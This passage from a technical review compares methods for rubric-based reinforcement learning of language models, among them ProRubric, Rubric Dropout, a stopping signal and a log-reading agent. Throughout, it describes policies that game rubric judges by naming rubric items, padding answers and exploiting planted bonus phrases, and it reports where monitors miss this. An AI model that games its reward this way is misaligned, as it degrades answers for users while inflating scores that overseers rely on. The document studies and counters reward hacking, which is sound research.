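The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, arranging tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if all of its criteria hold. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$, or avoids the fault that it describes, and 0 otherwise. For groups $I_1,\dots,I_K$, the reward is

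$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i\in I_k}|w_i|$$

Suppose that a rubric has one group of three equally weighted criteria. The policy makes the right triage decision with probability 0.3 and meets each of two easy criteria with probability 0.9. Under a sum, the expected reward is $(p_1+p_2+p_3)/3$, so improving any of the probabilities pays one third of the improvement. If all three criteria must hold and they are independent, the expected reward is $p_1p_2p_3$. The payment for improving one probability is then the product of the other two:

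| Criterion | Probability now | Payment rate under a sum | Payment rate if all three must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct triage | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| First easy criterion | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Second easy criterion | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

Raising the triage probability from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.081 to the expected reward instead of 0.033. Triage now adds three times as much reward as an easy criterion, even though its nominal weight hasn't changed.

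The incentive weakens when a group contains several hard criteria. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the expected reward rises by only 0.09 times any improvement in one hard criterion's probability, which is less than under a sum. Large groups also cause a problem, because a policy that rarely completes them gets no reward to learn from. When the researchers merged each rubric's criteria into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares received identical rewards. That version still reached an appropriateness of 36.9, but its coverage was 1.5 points below ProRubric's.

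Other methods single out the criteria that an answer must not fail. Yu and colleagues also object that a weighted sum lets extra criteria make up for essential ones. Their reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) also sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its criteria against reward hacking. If triage alone were essential in the example above, the reward for improving it would be 0.93, compared with 0.10 for improving an easy criterion. But 70% of answers would then receive no reward, however good the rest of their advice.

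ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge reads the description and gives one verdict, so the product in the formula is an idealised account of what the judge does.

The 32 criteria for the car accident became four groups. Recognising the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, explaining the possible causes 118, describing the tests 36 and communicating clearly 20. An answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 174 points, or 75% of the reward, because the group scores are added together. ProRubric makes it harder to offset a missed criterion with points from the same stage of the protocol, but points from other stages can still make up for it.

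With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 45.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which is 10.8 and 16.3 points higher than with the weighted sum. The 4-billion-parameter model's coverage was also higher, at 35.0. The policy answered the message about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria. On MedQA it scored 65.1, almost the same as the untrained model, while the model trained with the weighted sum lost 2.6 points.

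Even so, 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper calls this a trade-off because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the conversation-specific criteria. The rubric-free judges disagreed about which model's answers were better. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answer 67% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's 80% of the time. ProRubric's answers still average 9,800 characters.

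### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal, with the gains concentrated in completeness and presence-based criteria, and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to the weighted sum. Its best evidence is the run that used ProRubric's groups but left the criteria's wording unchanged. That run recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum, or about a third. At 8 billion parameters, the same change produced 11.4 points of ProRubric's 16.3-point gain.

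One overall rating recovered slightly more, 10.7 points, also without changing the text. But this is less clearly a change in aggregation alone, because a judge that gives an overall rating can apply standards that the rubric doesn't mention. The edit test suggests that it did. These are the changes in reward, in points out of 100, under each method:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric | One overall rating |
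|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |

The criteria don't forbid needless tests, yet the overall rating fell by 4.5 points when one appeared, so the judge must have applied that penalty without a criterion for it. ProRubric's failure clauses have a similar effect because they add new conditions to the rubric, which means ProRubric changes more than how the criteria are combined. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, which suggests that they account for only a small part of the gain in medicine.

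The bottom row fits the paper's explanation less well. Dropping the key advice lowers the reward only slightly under every method, including ProRubric. One reason may be that the untrained model already fails many groups, and omitting the advice can't lower the score of a group that already gets zero. Before training, at least, the new rewards differ from the sum mainly in giving less credit for added items. The better results may therefore come mostly from answers that bury the decision under less extra material, rather than from answers that make the right decision more often.

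A further experiment tested missing criteria directly. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They did this with each of the three rewards:

| Reward | Appropriateness, original rubric | Appropriateness, with the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
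| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Under the weighted sum, adding the criterion gained 8.2 points, nearly as much as regrouping. Coverage didn't fall (33.7 compared with 32.1). The paper excludes the criterion from its method because it closely resembles what the physician criteria test. It also has the same weight as an average ProRubric group, which makes it between a sixth and a third of the enlarged rubric, whereas an ordinary criterion is worth about 3%.

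The training judge didn't apply this criterion very accurately. Adding rubric terms to the untrained model's answers raised the failure rate from 54.0% to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures on the untrained model's answers and rated 52% of them unjustified. The criterion seems to have mostly penalized extra material, but it still recovered almost a third of the loss.

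The results therefore support both explanations. Changing the aggregation helps with or without the added criterion, and adding the criterion helps under every form of aggregation. Together, the two changes recover up to 18 of the 28 points. The remaining 10 could come from compensation between groups, from faults that no criterion mentions, or from false credit by Doubao-mini. The paper's controls don't settle whether false credit contributes, but repeating the comparison with a stronger training judge would test this.

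## Where rubric gains hold up, and what happens outside medicine

Training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria doesn't always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same kind of reward, the same training judge and the same number of steps to train separate Qwen3-4B policies for writing, dialogue and science. In writing, judges that never saw a rubric preferred the trained policy almost every time.

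### Four domains and two judges

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared the trained and untrained models' answers on about 300 pairs in each domain, following the same instructions as in medicine. The table gives the number of pairs that the untrained model won, that had no clear winner, and that the trained policy won. The percentages are the untrained model's share of clear wins, averaged over three training seeds:

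| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: untrained / unclear / trained | Untrained share | GPT-5.6-luna: untrained / unclear / trained | Untrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0 / 8 / 292 | 0.0% | 4 / 30 / 266 | 1.4% |
| Dialogue | 45 / 117 / 138 | 24.3% | 81 / 114 / 99 | 44.9% |
| Science | 3 / 35 / 262 | 1.2% | 151 / 134 / 15 | 90.3% |
| Medicine | 136 / 93 / 71 | 65.7% | 229 / 55 / 16 | 93.6% |

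In dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy about three times as often as the untrained model. GPT-5.6-luna also chose the trained policy more often, but the policy's share varied by about 7 points between seeds, so the result is hard to distinguish from an even split.

It isn't clear why writing improves so much. The writing rubrics are much like the medical ones, with around 30 positive criteria per prompt, so a long list without penalties can't be enough to cause a decline. The paper suggests that policies trained on writing may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Extra detail may also suit a story or an essay better than a medical answer.

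Two models that agree may still both favor polished, detailed prose. The paper leaves human studies to future work, so the writing result still depends on model judges.

### The split over science

GPT-5.6-luna's figure of 90.3% for science leaves out the 134 pairs on which it had no clear preference. Across all 300 pairs, it chose the untrained model about half the time and the trained policy 5% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy 87% of the time. These counts imply that the two judges gave opposite verdicts on at least 113 pairs.

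DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded the science answers on four general criteria, one at a time. The criteria were whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The trained policy's pass rate fell by 35 to 36 points on leaving out unhelpful or repeated material and by 14 to 18 points on suiting the user's situation. It rose by 1 point on dealing with the main request first.

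DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the trained answers padded. Among the trained answers it preferred, at most 1% passed the criterion against unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It apparently preferred them because they were more complete, whereas GPT-5.6-luna seems to have given more weight to the padding. Both verdicts are defensible, because the instructions put answering the question first and avoiding unnecessary length last but don't specify how much extra text a more complete answer justifies.

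Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges also preferred the untrained model in science, although their instructions favoured short, accurate answers.

Scoring against an answer key avoids this dispute, at least for factual knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, the 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 41.1 to 44.7 and the 8-billion-parameter policy from 42.9 to 49.8. The smaller model's gain is uncertain, because its three seeds scored 46.8, 48.0 and 39.4. The results fit the modest GPQA gain in *Rubrics as Rewards* and suggest that training didn't damage the models' scientific knowledge. They don't show whether a researcher would prefer the longer explanations.

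A study would report near-total success in science if it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its reference judge, and failure if it used GPT-5.6-luna. Averaging the two judges' scores would give a middling result that matches neither. Separate ratings for completeness, relevance and accuracy are more useful, because the judges may agree on those and differ only in how they weigh them.

Comparisons with clinicians show a similar problem. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compared its reward model with a clinician consensus on 521 pairs of answers. Among the pairs where both had a preference, they agreed on clarity and concision in all 152 cases and on organisation in 70 of 72, but on accuracy and completeness in only 147 of 205 (71.7%). A judge can match clinicians almost perfectly on presentation and still be unreliable on medical content. *Bridging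 the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), which studied advice for discharged patients, also found that blinded physicians and model judges ranked the underlying models differently.

### A small gain in search queries

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, published in October 2026, applies a rubric to a much narrower task, training Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite a question as a search query. A fixed search system then finds passages, and a fixed language model answers the question from them.

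Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria. The most heavily weighted one asks whether the query keeps the meaning of the original question. The others cover important names and terms, specificity, and clean wording. A judge model scores each criterion from 0 to 2, and the reward is

$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

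The retrieval part depends on whether the search returns passages that contain a known answer. The rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward, so even at its highest weight it counted for less than the automatic check. These are the results on 9,000 held-out questions, with the rubric at 15%:

| Training reward | Answer in top 3 passages | Answer in top 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question used as the query) | 71.9% | 83.3% |
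| Hit or miss | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Graded retrieval score and rubric | 74.0% | 83.9% |

Adding the rubric to the graded retrieval score put the answer in the top three passages for about 185 more questions. A program checks this by looking for the known answer, so a lenient judge can't inflate the result. The rubric also helped when the test differed from training. A rewriter trained for the top ten passages without the rubric scored 69.0% on the top three, lower than the original question's score, while the versions with the rubric scored about 73.6%. Here the automatic measure was a narrower target than the rubric, and adding the rubric made the policy less dependent on that measure.

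The final answers improved much less. The two rubric-free judges' average rating rose from 0.743 to at most 0.755 when the answering model saw three passages, and from 0.753 to at most 0.762 with ten. The larger gain is about an eighth of a point on the judges' ten-point scale. Both judges rated the answers higher at every rubric weight than they did with the policy trained on retrieval alone, but the comparison doesn't include the untrained rewriter.

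The judges are also weak. One is Mistral-7B, and the paper identifies the other only as OpenCompass, which is the name of an evaluation platform. Their weakness may matter little here, because they can check each answer against the correct one. Their average disagreement of 0.12 is the standard deviation of their two scores. One judge averages 0.64 and the other 0.85, and a constant difference of that size would alone produce about 0.11, so the 0.12 does little to support the paper's claim that they score independently.

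### Research plans rated by experts

Expert ratings provide stronger evidence. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. Llama 4 Maverick extracted research goals, rubrics and reference solutions from published papers, and Claude Sonnet 4 selected the best. One goal is to design a system that improves the documentation language models use to operate software tools. The ten criteria for this goal include full automation and a way to determine when to stop revising.

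A frozen copy of the untrained model graded the plans. Its advantage over the policy was that it could see the rubric and the reference solution. For each criterion, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws, and being efficient in cost and effort. A criterion earned credit only if that part of the plan violated none of the guidelines. Goel and colleagues found that small graders were often too lenient, so they prompted the grader to list the plan's weaknesses before scoring it.

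Early runs produced much longer plans. The researchers then limited the final plan to 750 words and subtracted a full point if it ran over. A plan that met six of the ten criteria would earn 0.6 within the limit and −0.4 over it. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. Three experts rated each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of the ratings, and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's.

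When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. This is no more decisive than the 70%, because three independent raters who each had a 70% chance of preferring the trained plan would produce about the same split. They would agree on the trained plan for about 34 goals in 100 and on the untrained one for about 3. The experts seem to have shared a leaning towards the trained model without agreeing much about particular plans.

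The experts thought the trained model's plans met the requirements better (77.1%), were sounder (72.5%) and would lead to better results (73.4%). But they found them clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time and more feasible only 36.4% of the time. As in medicine, rubric training made the output more thorough and more complicated, but this time the experts thought the added thoroughness was worth the complication.

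The experts, though, rated plans from the step 100 checkpoint, before the end of the training run. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the policy during training, and from about step 120 its scores began to diverge from the training grader's, which kept rising. Later plans contained more superfluous detail. The training grader's scores for cost efficiency also rose while Claude Sonnet 4's fell, which fits the experts' verdict on feasibility. The human result therefore supports a checkpoint that Goel and colleagues chose partly because the scores from Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger judge, had not yet diverged.

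The team also trained on goals from medical papers and from preprints in other fields. Three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4, scored the trained policies as having relative gains of at least 10%. Experts didn't rate those plans. On the machine-learning plans, the three models' majority vote agreed with the experts only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models may still detect an average improvement over hundreds of plans, but they don't reliably predict which of two plans an expert would choose.

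### Clinicians' ratings of a trained agent

Medicine also has a favourable result, from a commercial model rated by clinicians. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations with simulated patients. The agent asks questions, then submits a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and notes. Some patients withhold a decisive fact until asked directly. One has swollen lips and takes "a blood pressure pill", and the agent must ask its name to learn that it is lisinopril, the cause of the swelling.

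Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each consultation and was given the correct diagnosis. Most of the reward was a weighted sum of 26 ratings, with one third of the weight on management and two ninths on diagnosis. A perfect consultation earned 3 points. The agent then lost up to 3 points for serious faults, so a dangerous treatment could cancel all the points it had earned. In scenarios designed to test safety, it also lost 3 points for missing a warning sign or underestimating the urgency, so an agent that had earned 2.4 points would finish at −0.6.

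Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases, for the completeness of its questions in 90.7%, and for its management plan in 75.3%. Both agents worked inside a system that experts had already tuned for consultations, so better instructions alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

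Liévin and colleagues also report automated results, which are less independent because they come from the reward's own rubric or from the same Gemini model. On held-out safety scenarios, the rate of missed warning signs fell from 45.5% to 31.5%, but the rate of underestimated urgency barely changed, from 4.0% to 4.5%. Failures remain frequent, and Liévin and colleagues call for tests with real patients.

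The paper also reports that, without a penalty on long conversations, the agent went through exhaustive lists of symptoms instead of asking the questions that would separate likely diagnoses. The final reward included a penalty that rose from 0.1 points at 30 turns to 1 point at 40, but the median conversation still grew from about 18 to 23 turns in the first 100 steps. The pressure to be exhaustive therefore isn't limited to small open models. NAVER's team saw something similar when the weighted sum doubled the length of its medical model's answers. Both systems are specialised for medicine, so these results don't show how common the problem is when companies train general-purpose models.

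### What goes with a gap

No experiment varies all the conditions that differ between these studies, so any explanation of why some gains hold up is an inference across studies. The table sets out the main differences:

| Task | Training judge | Control on length | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Doubao-mini | Penalty above 4,096 tokens | Both judges prefer the untrained model |
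| Science answers | Doubao-mini | Penalty above 4,096 tokens | Judges split |
| Writing | Doubao-mini | Penalty above 4,096 tokens | Both judges prefer the trained policy |
| Search queries | A fixed judge model | Small penalty above 240 characters | Small gain under both judges |
| Research plans | Copy of the untrained policy | Penalty above 750 words | Experts prefer the trained policy |
| Consultations | Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the diagnosis | Penalty from 30 turns | Clinicians prefer the trained agent |

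Judge strength alone can't explain these results. Doubao-mini supplied the rewards for both the best and the worst result in the four-domain comparison, and the research-plan grader was no stronger than the policy it trained. A strong judge with the correct diagnosis probably helped in the consultations, but the experiment didn't include a run with a weaker judge for comparison.

Training length matters within a run, as it did for the research plans, but it doesn't predict which task will get worse. Most of the medical decline came in the first 50 steps, while the research plans were still improving at step 100. The query rewriter trained on a full pass through 79,000 questions, about four times as many prompts as the medical policies trained on, with no sign of a collapse. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model may have prevented one.

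More substantive criteria seem to help, though not reliably. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its editing test in all four domains and compared the results with the change in appropriateness after training. Here appropriateness is the score on the four general criteria. All figures are in points out of 100:

| Domain | Reward for naming a rubric item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Change in appropriateness |
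|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

A science criterion might require deriving a threshold energy and give no credit for merely mentioning the topic. The medical rubrics give the most credit for bare mentions, and medicine declines the most. But the science rubrics give the least credit for them, and science still declines more than dialogue. The writing rubrics give almost as much credit for added substance as the medical ones, yet writing improves. The science rubrics are also much shorter and include negative weights. The paper acknowledges that four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

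The harm caused by an omission may explain more. A research plan with one unnecessary experiment is still useful, and a colleague can remove the experiment. But a medical answer that buries the instruction to call an ambulance may fail at the only thing that mattered. The consultations were also medical, but their reward heavily penalized dangerous mistakes. The important factor seems to be whether the reward penalizes a serious omission in proportion to the harm it would cause the user.

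Every favourable result except those in writing and dialogue also used a fairly tight length limit. In medicine, the average answer after training was 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,900 tokens at four characters per token, which was well below the point where the length penalty began. But halving the maximum length barely helped in medicine, so a length limit can't fix a reward that undervalues the main decision.

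The favourable studies also had more chances to succeed. Goel and colleagues adjusted their grader and length limit during development and used a stronger judge to pick a checkpoint before the experts saw any plans. The medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were a baseline, and nobody was trying to make them work.

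## Stopping, randomising or discounting the reward during training

Stopping early is the simplest remedy that leaves the rubric as written, but it requires knowing when to stop. The training reward often rises until the end of the run, so it doesn't show when to stop, and having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Goel and colleagues used a stronger judge to help choose an early checkpoint for their research plans.

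### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal, the self-internalization gap, that needs no outside judge. A policy scores much better with the panel when its instructions contain the rubric, so its own rubric-guided answers can serve as a target. The gap measures how far the policy's ordinary behaviour is from that target.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable each of these answers is, once with the rubric in view and once with only the user's question:

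$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to prompt $i$, $N$ is 300, $K$ is 10, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. An answer written with the rubric in context is normally more probable with the rubric than without it, so $\Delta$ is negative on average. If $\ell$ were −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, $\Delta$ would be −0.3, and a typical token would be about 0.74 times as probable without the rubric. The closer $\Delta$ is to zero, the less effect the rubric has on what the policy would write.

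In each of the four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving in the middle of the run, while the training reward peaked at the last or second-to-last checkpoint. With GPT-OSS-120B, all the measures peaked near the end.

The timing of the peaks is better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise steeply and then flatten will be strongly correlated. Only the runs with GPT-4o-mini really test the timing, since in the others a developer could simply have trained to the end. Two larger policies, trained on the medical prompts with the same weak judge, provide further tests:

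| Policy | Panel's score peaks | $\Delta$ peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Step 400 | Step 325 |

Stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13% of panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. These percentages appear to be points out of 100, since the smallest policy's panel score fell by about 2 points after its peak. The peak of $\Delta$ marked the right place to stop, but stopping late would have lost less than 2 points in these runs. The signal would be more valuable in a run like Yang and colleagues' science training, where the independent score fell by about 22 points, but neither paper tests it there.

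$\Delta$ could also move towards zero if the rubric-guided answers got worse and came to resemble the ordinary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. The panel's score for the rubric-guided answers was stable, staying between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers lengthened most in the runs where $\Delta$ stalled.

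However, $\Delta$ measures how closely the policy's behaviour resembles following the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric omits. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, $\Delta$ kept improving to the end, so a developer relying on it would have let the run continue, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

Stopping early also can't make up for a weak judge. On HealthBench, even the best checkpoint from the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored below the later checkpoints from the run with GPT-OSS-120B.

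### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues had a language-model agent read the training logs to estimate when hacking began. Because they had planted the biases in CHERRL, they could compare its estimate with a known reference.

The agent sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from each training step. It doesn't see the clean score or the bonus separately, and nobody tells it what was planted. It usually begins by comparing early and late answers to find a suspicious pattern. It then uses statistical tools and its own Python code to measure how common the pattern is at various steps, narrows down when it spreads, and reports a starting step with supporting evidence.

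The comparison covers the six runs in which hacking occurred. One baseline is Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus, with access to the same logs. Another is a fixed monitor, also based on Qwen3.5-plus, which reads the reasoning and answers for three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The range in the second column shows how much the reference varies with the thresholds that define the onset:

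| Planted preference | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions: particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions: fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Medicine: particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| Medicine: blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
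| Medicine: self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |

The agent was off by an average of 20 steps and Claude Code by 33. Most of the agent's error came from the fixed-structure run, where its estimate still fell within the reference range. Claude Code's largest error was 104 steps, on particular words in instruction following. When Claude Code ran on three of Anthropic's models instead, its average error was between 45 and 70 steps. The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs, and a version that could also see the rewards missed three of the six runs.

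The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what it was. In the medical run with particular words, it correctly cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but labelled the problem length inflation. A developer who relied on that label might add a length penalty without fixing the real cause.

All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without it. The agent also read the logs after training, when it could compare early answers with late ones where the pattern was well established. In a separate development trial with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and dated the start of the hacking to step 631 instead of 116. To stop a live run, it would have to recognise the pattern from the early part of the log alone.

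Planted patterns such as a repeated phrase are probably easier to find than a medical answer that hints at a required fact without stating it. But the agent costs only about $0.05 per run, so a developer could use it to decide which checkpoints to examine more closely.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues let training continue but change the reward at every step. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward. They modelled it on dropout in neural networks, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

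Let $m_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. With weights $w_k$ and verdicts $s_k$, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Dropout uses a mask, a list of zeros and ones, to select which criteria count toward the reward. At least three criteria always count, and the program draws a new mask for each prompt at every training step. The training judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra judge calls. Evaluation uses every criterion.

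All answers to a prompt must share a mask, because GRPO rewards an answer for beating the others in its group. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria and two answers meet only the first three. With separate masks, the program might score the first answer on criteria 1 to 3 and the second on criteria 4 to 6. The rewards would be 1 and 0, and training would favour the first answer by luck. With a shared mask, both answers always receive the same reward. Sharing also makes the denominator the same for the whole group, so it cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

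Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for why dropout might help. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, so that the answer's lead over the group in points is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead that remains, $\tilde u$, has

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

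On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead by the same factor, which GRPO's scaling largely removes, but it makes some leads noisier than others. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the first and about 1.2 for the second. The first answer loses its whole lead half the time, so a trick that satisfies just one criterion gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement.

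Dropout may also be risky for the same reason. In a medical rubric, the criterion with the most weight may be the instruction to call an ambulance, and dropout makes the reward for meeting it noisier too. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they haven't tested this. They also present the variance argument as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

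### What dropout changed

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent judge. The table shows Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600, on HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science:

| Policy | Medicine: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
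| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping half the criteria gained 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Peak scores rose much less, from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. Dropout therefore helps mainly by slowing the later decline. In science, Sonnet's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak to step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

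The medical gains may be largely due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the policy trained without dropout averaged 23.2, so the 3-point gain in the table disappeared in the second run. The larger policy's 2.0-point gain comes from a single run and is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, although it also comes from a single run.

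A test of different dropout rates on the larger medical policy fits this reading. The policy scored 28.7 with 20% of the criteria dropped, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend dropping 30% to 50%, but the dip at 40% suggests that differences of about a point mean little. The lower score at 60% could mean that the remaining criteria cover too little of what makes an answer good.

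Yang and colleagues found other signs that dropout made the policy less dependent on templates. In science, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choice is, averaged 0.347 late in training with dropout and 0.295 without. At step 600, Sonnet accepted more of the criteria about comparisons, limitations and impact, with smaller gains on generic criteria. In medicine, the largest gain was on criteria about taking the user's context into account, from 31.3% to 44.0% for the 8-billion-parameter policy. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, that figure rose only from 34.0% to 34.5%.

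Yang and colleagues also continued the larger policy's runs to two full passes through the training prompts. The policy with dropout kept its advantage over the one without, so the benefit wasn't just a short delay.

Dropout does little to correct for a judge that gives false credit on most criteria. Even with half the criteria dropped, the larger policy earned 97.6% of the full-rubric training reward in medicine, compared with 98.0% without dropout. GPT-4o-mini still gave far more credit than Sonnet, and the gap fell only from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science.

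### Similar criteria and reweighting

Dropping criteria independently works poorly when several are nearly the same. The rubric about nursemaid's elbow has three criteria about the injury becoming less common after age 5. If each is dropped half the time, all three are absent on only one step in eight, on average. On the other seven, a stock phrase about older children can still earn points.

Block dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, so these three criteria would be absent together about half the time. Before training, a small language model turns each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program groups criteria with similar numbers. This adds some preparation but no judge calls.

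The groups are only roughly right. One group in the nursemaid's elbow rubric combines the injury's medical name with the age when it is most common. These are separate facts, and a parent might need both.

Block dropout raised the average of Sonnet's scores late in training by 0.8 to 2.8 points compared with ordinary dropout at the same rate, across all six combinations of subject and model size. It also lowered the overclaim fraction by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The largest score gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is doubtful because it comes from the later of two pairs of runs (25.9 against 23.1), and ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair (26.2 against 25.1). The other five gains are small, and each comes from a single pair of runs.

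POW3R, a reweighting method, takes almost the opposite approach. It gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ and less to those that all or none of them meet. This makes sense if the aim is to learn quickly, because a criterion on which every answer gets the same verdict gives GRPO no training signal. But answers also differ on a criterion that the policy is starting to exploit, because only some of them use the trick. POW3R may therefore give that criterion extra weight just as the trick begins to spread.

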